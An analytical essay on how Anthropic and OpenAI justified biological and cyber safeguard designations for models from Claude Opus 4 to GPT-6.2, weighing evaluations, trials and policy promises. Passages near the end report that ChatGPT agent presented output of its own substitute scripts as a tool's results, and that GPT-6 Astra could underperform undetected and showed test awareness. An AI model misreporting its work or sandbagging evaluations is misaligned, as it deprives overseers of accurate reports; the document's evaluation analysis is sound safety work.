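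Another complaint is that the rule lets a developer avoid stating a finding. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The distinction didn't affect the choice of safeguards, because Anthropic's policy prescribed the same steps for both, but it may greatly affect the remaining risk. With the numbers in the starting example, the expected loss after safeguards is 0.8 units if p is 2%, and 36 units if p is 90%. Both models could carry the label "cannot rule out". A company that privately thought its model was probably dangerous could use the label to avoid admitting it, and outsiders couldn't tell. Publishing a range for p would answer the complaint, and even a sentence on which conclusion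 the evidence favored would help.

The rule also doesn't determine when a developer should withhold a model, because the formula only compares releasing with safeguards to releasing without them. If B is the benefit of release, releasing with safeguards is better than withholding only if B is greater than C + p(1 − r)L. In the starting example, this sum is 1.25 when p is at the cut-off and 41 when the model has certainly crossed the threshold. The same safeguards are appropriate in both cases, but the benefit needed to justify release is about 33 times larger in the second.

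Companies cover withholding a model in separate provisions. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, but if those failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, for security problems, delete the model's weights. In passages quoted by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI commits to halting development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies differ on this basic point. Under Meta's 2025 framework, crossing a threshold could lead the company to stop development or not release the model, while Anthropic and OpenAI used thresholds mainly to trigger further safeguards.

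The Astra case shows that uncertainty alone can delay a release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after OpenAI found it could not rule out Critical capability, it planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether slowing was enough. The commitment to halt applies to models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was at that level. The commitment also ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which it may already have done. OpenAI later released the model with restricted access to its most powerful hacking tools, a middle option between full release and withholding.

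The hardest objection to answer is that a developer may apply the rule at one threshold but not another. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which it then defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Similar doubts about biology had led it to treat Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the relevant threshold, but it kept its determination for Opus 4.6 and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

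Anthropic can reasonably argue that the cut-off for p should differ between thresholds, as the table above shows, because they call for different safeguards. The practical gap was also smaller than it looks. For a model over the research threshold, the policy required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, and the sabotage report provided much of that case. But the policy in force made no exception for thresholds where the evidence was subjective or the safeguards expensive. A developer that wants to use a higher cut-off for some thresholds should say so in advance.

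Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), an outside reviewer that also saw non-public material, found in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When the burden of proof is on the developer, poor support is a reason to apply the safeguards, even though the conclusion may still be true.

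Ziosi and colleagues find the same unevenness between companies, and add that developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. Without a margin for weak elicitation or later improvements, a developer may rule out a dangerous capability that it would otherwise have been unsure about.

### A later test with novices in a laboratory

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided in mid-2025 to take precautions over biology, nobody had published a large trial of whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. Google DeepMind could consider preliminary results from an outside trial of this kind when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro that November. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the full results of a large trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with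 little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models. The participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The AI group could use the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, the Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped without one of the main safeguards that the 2025 designations triggered.

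Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the gap was just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

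These results are evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 turned ordinary novices into competent virologists. They don't show that the precautionary designations were mistaken, because the developers had claimed only that they could not rule out such help, or lacked definitive evidence either way, and they had to decide before the trial was finished. Experts and skilled forecasters at the time also expected a larger effect. In a companion study, they predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks.

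The trial could also easily have missed a real effect, since so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a developer counted a doubling as crossing its threshold and had put p at 20%. It should lower p to about 14% if it learns only that the trial found no significant difference. If it had counted only a tripling, it should lower p to about 7%. The AI group also did slightly worse, which is stronger evidence against a real effect than this calculation takes into account, but p would probably remain well above the 0.6% at which the safeguards in the starting example become worthwhile.

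The trial is a poor guide to the worst case. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to obtain them or carry out the whole process as one project. Participants could work only during the sessions, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might use the models more skilfully, and newer models may be more useful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of worst-case risk. They also tested access to all the models together, so the results can't be used to isolate the effect of Claude Opus 4.

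The trial has clearer implications for how developers interpret written tests. Frontier models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet novices who had those models for eight weeks did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without them. A developer that had ruled a model in on benchmark scores alone would probably have overestimated how much it helped novices in the lab.

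## How did Anthropic justify stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used for a released model, and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, its standard protections. In the models' system card, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but could not rule it out. It stated more firmly that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 and that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

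A model would cross Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold if it significantly helped people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compared what such people could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. The policy's main text refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, but its appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helped only with obtaining a weapon would therefore meet the appendix's definition, but perhaps not the main text's.

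Nearly all the published evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and does not publish the results of the nuclear and radiological tests it runs with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. It also withheld some sensitive thresholds and results, so some gaps in the public argument may be deliberate.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, taken at different points in training, including versions that did not refuse dangerous requests. It compiled the highest scores from any snapshot into an internal report. A second team criticised the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The system card mostly gives the final models' scores, so the decision-makers may have seen higher scores than the public did.

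### The weapons-planning trial

One test measured uplift directly. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each model group's score by the control group's. Uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

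Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the cut-off to rule out ASL-3.

Anthropic attributes the thresholds to a threat analysis that it did not publish. The upper threshold could not be reached in this trial because the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, the maximum was 0.75. Stein-Perlman calls the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

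A model could have reached the lower cut-off, but the trial was too small to show which side of it Opus 4 was on. Anthropic reports the control group's average score as 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true average were 22%, Opus 4's uplift would be about 2.9, above the cut-off. At the ends of the margin, 12% and 38%, the uplift would be about 5.3 and 1.7. Anthropic therefore had good reason not to treat the measured uplift of 2.53 as a pass.

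### Expert judgment and laboratory protocols

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models over three days. Anthropic asked them whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, but set no numerical threshold. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, although both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic published these conclusions but not the experts' report, so readers can't tell which parts were affected or how much the risk increased.

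In two longer tests, the models worked as agents, using tools over many steps to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between called for further evaluation. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second.

The 83% score was above the rule-in threshold, but Anthropic concluded only that Opus 4's results increased its "level of concern". It could have argued that a model's best score in five attempts doesn't measure the consistent, reliable performance that, elsewhere in the card, it says rule-in tests require. But it didn't make that argument about this result, or explain why it had set the thresholds at 50% and 80%.

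### Four tests with little visible weight

The clearest threshold was the experts' average score of 22.1% on the virology troubleshooting test. Anthropic used the harder version of the test, which SecureBio had also given to OpenAI's o3. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 all reached the threshold, so Anthropic treated the test as saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

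Deloitte also wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. To reach the threshold, a model had to match or beat experts with PhDs on more than 80% of them, which means at least 27. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considers the scores unreliable because they depend on human grading. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 80%, and Stein-Perlman calls this threshold absurd too. CBRN-3 is about help for novices, and a novice who could outdo experts on half of the questions would already have had a lot of help.

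Anthropic set the threshold for LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, at human-level performance on all four parts it used. Opus 4 reached that level on three parts and fell far short on the fourth, which involves reading figures. Anthropic gives no reason for requiring all four. It also ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools, although its policy required it to consider the resources a realistic attacker would have. As Stein-Perlman's post points out, Anthropic had said in its card for Sonnet 3.7 that this test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It did not repeat the warning for Claude 4.

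The last test, also from SecureBio, measured whether a model could design DNA that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. To reach the threshold, a model had to succeed completely for at least one of ten pathogens. Every model could do one or the other, but none could do both.

### Did any single result decide it?

Anthropic does not explain how it combined the results. Setting them side by side shows how little the thresholds alone could have determined:

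| Test | Opus 4 against the threshold | Sonnet 4 against the threshold | Opus 4 compared with Sonnet 3.7 | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Below the lower cut-off | Below the lower cut-off | Much higher | Stated reason for caution |
| Expert red-teaming | No numerical threshold | No numerical threshold | Riskier in some areas | Stated reason for caution |
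| Long virology tasks | Above rule-in on one, between the thresholds on the other | Between the thresholds on both | Much higher | Stated reason for caution |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above | Above | Slightly higher | None (saturated) |
| Weapons knowledge | Below | Below | Slightly lower | Little (unreliable grading) |
| LAB-Bench | Below | Below | Higher on three of four parts | Not stated |
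| DNA screening | Below | Below | Same outcome | Not stated |

Under Anthropic's numerical thresholds alone, the only difference between the two new models would have been Opus 4's 83% on one virology task. The decision fits Opus 4's improvement over Sonnet 3.7 much better, since the three results Anthropic cites as reasons for caution all showed a clear increase in ability or risk.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published with the models, confirms that the comparison was decisive. Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had performed clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. The argument also depends on how close Sonnet 3.7 had been to the threshold. Anthropic had judged that model far enough below the threshold for ASL-2, but had warned that future models would soon be near or over it. A large improvement on Sonnet 3.7 was therefore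 a good reason for doubt, and under the policy doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. The comparison can't establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The evaluation results may have mattered less to the choice of safeguards than the system card suggests. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to use stronger protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them in use. Opus 4 would therefore probably have launched with ASL-3 protections even with much lower scores. The tests could still have changed Anthropic's stated reason, from being unable to rule out the need for these protections to taking a purely voluntary precaution. They could also have shown that Opus 4 needed ASL-4.

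Anthropic's two documents also use "required" differently. In the system card, Anthropic lists ASL-3 as the standard "required for Claude Opus 4", but in the activation report it says it has not determined whether ASL-3 is required. These statements are consistent if "required" refers in the system card to what the policy called for while the model's abilities were uncertain, and in the activation report to what its actual abilities would call for. Anthropic revised the system card in July and September 2025 but left the wording of the determination unchanged.

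### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Two results support Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was well under the 2.8 cut-off, and the Deloitte experts found its improvements too small to increase harm.

On the virology tasks, however, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the range where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic correctly concluded that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but this meant only that the test had not shown Sonnet 4 to be dangerous. The policy required Anthropic to show that the model was not dangerous. Anthropic may have counted the trial and the red-teaming as the further evaluation, but it doesn't say so.

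The trial is also weaker evidence than Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 makes it seem. Participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. And if the control group's true average were 15%, which is within the reported margin, Sonnet 4's uplift would be exactly 2.8. Anthropic called the results initial and planned more testing, but did not expect it to change the determination.

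Anthropic observes throughout the card that Sonnet 4 is less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objects that this doesn't mean Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. Suppose the trial had measured uplift perfectly, but the level at which uplift becomes dangerous was unknown. If that level were 1.6, both models would be dangerous. If it were 2, only Opus 4 would be, and if it were 3, neither would. Sonnet 4 is weaker than Opus 4 in all three cases, so knowing that it is weaker isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous.

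Comparing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 3.7 is more useful, because Anthropic had already ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4's uplift was only slightly higher, and it did slightly worse on the troubleshooting and knowledge tests. Anthropic could have based its case on this comparison, but the case would have depended on its earlier judgment of Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 4's distance from the ASL-3 thresholds of concern inconsistently. In the system card, it writes that the model "remained below" them, while in a footnote to the activation report, it claims that the model "did not approach" them.

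### Why Opus 4 did not need ASL-4

Anthropic defined the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. To cross it, Opus 4 would have had to be far more useful than CBRN-3 required.

Anthropic also had evidence that Claude Opus 4 did not need the even stronger ASL-4 safeguards. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days discussing weapons design with versions of the model and concluded that it was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree. The model gave some help in at least one place, but was about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without refusals. Anthropic also used six computational biology tasks developed with the company Faculty. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of them. Many answers to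 the other two scored above it, but Anthropic found that models could sometimes get high scores by looking up or remembering published results, which isn't the skill needed to design something new.

The third test used questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 45% and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41%, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence. It had no clear threshold for the test, and it warns that comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual approach to danger. That warning also applies to the expert's comparison with Sonnet 3.7.

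When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4's score rose to 81%. Anthropic prefers the average score because an attacker would not know which answers were right. This is reasonable for novices, but CBRN-4 concerns teams of trained biologists, who would be better at recognising a good answer and could test the promising ones.

Anthropic also had to test Opus 4 against AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Tests on shorter software tasks gave mixed results. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult programming problems, below the threshold of more than half, but succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts at a data-cleaning task, above the 20% threshold. Anthropic therefore relied on harder tests, and this time it did identify one set as "load-bearing", its first internal suite of AI research tasks.

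Opus 4's results on that suite were uneven. It made one piece of code about 73 times faster, a record for the test, but remained below the threshold on the hardest version. It sped up the training of a small language model by an average of just under 3 times, compared with 4 times for an expert. On a second suite, it did worse than Sonnet 3.7. All the Anthropic researchers surveyed, who had an interest in the outcome but knew what the work involved, agreed that the model could not do the job.

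Anthropic argued this conclusion better than the one about Sonnet 4. The tests of advanced weapons work were weak, but their results were consistent with the expert's opinion, and a model that still made critical errors when helping novices was unlikely to turn junior biologists into a world-class team. For Sonnet 4, the threshold was much closer and Anthropic had more evidence about it, but it did not explain why it could rule the model out despite results in its own "further evaluation" range.

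### Had Anthropic defined ASL-4 in time?

Anthropic needed some definition of ASL-4 to rule out the need for it. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The policy's list of commitments is more specific, with a promise to define ASL-4 evaluations before first training an ASL-3 model. A table adds that Anthropic would define both the ASL-4 capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was close to having them.

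When Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had abandoned this promise, because its latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its safety assessments, commented in a personal capacity that the accusation was false, pointing to the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds and noting that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release. Lovely updated the article but still argued that the original promise had also covered the warning-sign evaluations, which the policy still lacked.

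The texts support each side on different parts of ASL-4:

| Part of ASL-4 | Promised in 2023? | Position when Anthropic released Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | In the policy since March 2025 |
| Evaluations | Yes, before training an ASL-3 model | Not in the policy; Anthropic described its tests in the system card |
| Safeguards | Arguably | For weapons, left to "a future update" |

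The promise arguably covered safeguards because, according to a footnote in the 2023 policy, "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures. On that reading, Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, only the ability that would trigger it. Of Hubinger's two examples, AI R&D-4 is also weaker than CBRN-4. Under the 2025 policy, a model at AI R&D-4 needed only ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals. CBRN-4 was the threshold that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards.

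In two steps, Anthropic had changed its promise to define the next safety level's evaluations in advance. In October 2024, it committed to adding ASL-4 thresholds and to assessing any model that passed the ASL-3 thresholds against the new ones before deploying it. It kept that commitment with Opus 4. The changelog for the October version does not mention the older promise about evaluations. On 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release, Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold and expressly dropped the older promise. Its version history page describes the March changes as "minor updates". Anthropic explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

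Anthropic therefore complied with the policy in force when it released Opus 4, but did not keep its 2023 promise. It published thresholds before the release, but probably not before training began, since the model's training data extended to March 2025. Anthropic could argue that the 2023 deadline never arrived, because it had not determined that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. That defence would be narrow, because Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3.

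The missing evaluations matter more to an outsider than the missing description of safeguards, because Opus 4 would not have needed those safeguards if Anthropic's conclusion was right. If Anthropic had published its ASL-4 tests and cut-offs before training the model, readers could have compared the results with a standard Anthropic chose before seeing them. Instead, readers first saw the tests for Opus 4 alongside its scores, and one of the three biology tests had no clear threshold.

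## What evidence led OpenAI to treat models as "High" capability?

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Test results had improved much less before OpenAI's decision than before Anthropic's. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product designated High for biological risk.

The High threshold concerns helping novices with known biological and chemical threats. OpenAI focused its tests on biology, where it expects the worst harm, and used the results for chemistry too.

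OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the High threshold. It treated the agent as High as a precaution because its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI believed that several recent improvements could together take a model over the threshold, even if each one looked minor.

### The tests and the experts

OpenAI reported results on four sets of written questions. The text of the system card mostly compares the agent with experts and earlier models, while the charts show the scores:

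| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with web access was also above 20% at every stage |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that have gone wrong | 40% (average) | Above the baseline | At least as good; even GPT-4o beat the baseline |
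| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (expert consensus) | Below both | All lower than the agent |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two | Also between the two |

The consensus figure is the score a group of experts would get by giving its most common answer to each question. The agent had a clear lead only on the protocol questions, and even there it scored below the median expert.

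Eight outside testers from SecureBio found stronger signs of new ability. They judged the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that needed little research, and better on tasks that needed a lot. They also gave it ten very hard biology questions that required finding particular publications and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would do that well about 5% of the time, so the result is suggestive, although SecureBio had picked questions that suited the agent's strengths. The agent failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 also usually failed.

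SecureBio also asked the agent to obtain a pathogen in a simulation by evading an established control. The agent partly succeeded and got past an error that had often stopped earlier models. In another task, it couldn't install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students, and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. In their view, inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

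The experts therefore expected the agent to give the most help to people with more training than the novices in OpenAI's threshold, though they also warned about novices with resources and persistence. OpenAI's safeguards covered some of this wider danger, because OpenAI had also designed them to stop the agent from helping experts create known threats.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, most of them contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. They took hour-long quizzes about making anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. Each novice took one quiz with search engines and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

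OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. The results are good evidence against an effect of that size, but the abrin scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15. The participants also used the product with early versions of its safeguards on, so the trial measured how much it helped them under those safeguards. The High threshold depends on what the model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI reported no trial of novices using an unprotected version.

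### What had changed since o3?

In April 2025, OpenAI placed o3 below High in every category. It reported that o3 scored 59% on virology troubleshooting and 43% on the protocol questions, where the median expert scored 42%. In July, OpenAI lowered o3's protocol score after further work to remove contamination, which occurs when a model can find or remember the answers to a test. After that work, every model scored below the median expert on the protocol questions. The agent, which OpenAI treated as High, therefore had a lower published protocol score than o3 had when OpenAI judged it below High.

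Apart from this correction, OpenAI's main written tests were largely the same, so neither the tests nor the scores explain the new designation. The product's tools had changed much more. SecureBio's testers thought the agent could do some new things that would be particularly useful to an attacker because it could find and combine many sources. SecureBio's two virologists could also combine background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request more easily than with earlier models.

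OpenAI's written tests weren't well suited to measuring this change. When a model finds an answer online, OpenAI treats the score as inflated, because it wants to know whether the model can solve the problem itself. That makes sense if the model has found the answer key, but an attacker would benefit just as much from an answer the model looked up as from one it worked out.

In July, OpenAI also changed its judgment by counting several small improvements together instead of asking whether the latest one was large. This avoids the danger of approaching a threshold in steps that each look harmless, which Anthropic had also described. But the argument depends on how close o3 already was to High, which OpenAI did not publish. In hacking, too, the agent performed about as well as o3, but OpenAI kept it below High. The two decisions are consistent if o3 was close to High in biology and well below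 it in hacking, but readers cannot check this from what OpenAI published.

The safeguards may have influenced the timing, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason. It had been working on biology safeguards for more than a year and had described them publicly in June. Once a developer has built safeguards, applying them to another product takes less work, so precaution becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

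The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for using the High designation without definitive evidence. The decision was a reasonable precaution, since experts had found that the agent gave real help in some areas and the possible harm was severe. But OpenAI did not publish what result would have kept the agent below High, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the scores.

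### How later models inherited the designation

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced the High designation with the words "Similarly to ChatGPT agent" and then repeated its July explanation almost word for word. In February 2026, it extended the designation to cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Later in 2026, OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In its summary of the main safety points, OpenAI explained why the models were not Critical in cybersecurity, rather than why they were High. It said Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a whole attack on their own. For an August update to Sol and Luna, OpenAI kept the same designations and safeguards.

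Carrying a precaution over from one model to the next is sensible when each new model is at least as capable as the last. The developer doesn't have to prove the danger again, and one low test score doesn't remove the safeguards. But the label alone doesn't show how uncertain the original decision was. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 Sol are both labeled "High", although the evidence for Sol was much stronger. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge.

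By September 2026, OpenAI was also reporting results against "indicative thresholds" for High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the 80% expert consensus as the threshold on the know-how questions, which ChatGPT agent had failed to beat. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal and evasive answer counts as correct. The 90% is an upper limit, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. But if the 63% counts none of those responses as correct, Astra was right on about 86% of the questions it answered, which is also above the threshold.

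A newer test involves finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. Astra scored 48%, well above the threshold of 36.4%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. OpenAI may retire both this test and the earlier one because models are close to the tests' ceilings. These scores support the High designation better than anything OpenAI published about ChatGPT agent, but they come from written questions, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that such scores can be poor predictors of what novices achieve.

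OpenAI's wording has also become firmer. It "treated" ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 as High in biology, but in November 2026 it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold. This looks like a move from a precaution to a finding, though OpenAI may not intend such a sharp distinction. In August, it described GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed at the High" level in cybersecurity after saying that it was only treating the model as High.

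### Why GPT-6.2 is below Critical in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. Its threat model for Critical concerns an expert who uses a model to develop a new pathogen. OpenAI treated both models as High, implicitly concluding that neither was Critical.

GPT-6 Astra's scores from September show how far OpenAI's models were from the Critical thresholds shortly before. OpenAI gave that model four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, three of them new and using unpublished results:

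| Task | GPT-6 Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will package properly (rank correlation) | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein's activity (R²) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which mammals' cell receptors let bat coronaviruses in (composite score) | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how a virus that infects bacteria, and DNA in its host, will mutate (error, lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

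Astra scored 0.40 on the protein task, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30, and about the same as Sol on the gene-therapy virus and the coronaviruses. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 made a small net gain on the Critical-level tests and did slightly worse on the High-level ones.

The tasks are all harmless stand-ins for weapons work. OpenAI argues that the protein task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited Critical capabilities. This is a reasonable way to rule out a capability only for attacks that depend on the kind of prediction the task tests. An expert could use specialised biological software for the predictions and the language model for the rest.

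The four prediction tasks mainly concern the design of new threats, which is one of several ways a model might help. At a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, OpenAI settled on five bottlenecks to monitor: coming up with ideas, designing new threats, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. OpenAI also calls the thresholds for the prediction tasks preliminary. It set those for the three new tasks partly through a survey of 14 experts, and it expects to change its methods.

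The November tests covered more of these bottlenecks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of two pandemic experts who used an unprotected version of GPT-6.2 Astra to look for dangerous ideas. The experts found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or new threats. But they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, so the exercise is weaker evidence about what an expert could get from the model.

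To test laboratory automation, the company Sequitur Research had the model run a simulated project equivalent to several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. OpenAI has no indicative threshold for this test yet, so the result can inform a judgment, but readers can't tell what score would have counted as worrying.

SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, about three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%. Refusals did not lower this score because SecureBio counted only the questions that the model answered. An unprotected version scored 69.8% on evading the screening of DNA orders, down from 72.8%.

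These findings support the conclusion that there was "no large change since September". That rules out a Critical designation only if GPT-6 Astra was comfortably below the threshold for it. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the designation in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". He would worry more if OpenAI had not already designated them Critical in cybersecurity, presumably because that designation brings stricter controls. He also suspects a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

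OpenAI's results give some grounds for this suspicion. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and GPT-6 Astra had been able to underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to. That doesn't show that either model held back in biology. Oddly, though, in results from September, GPT-6 Astra scored zero on a protein-binding test that OpenAI was retiring, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the test's files contained a clue to the number of correct answers, but that flaw would normally raise scores, so it doesn't explain the fall.

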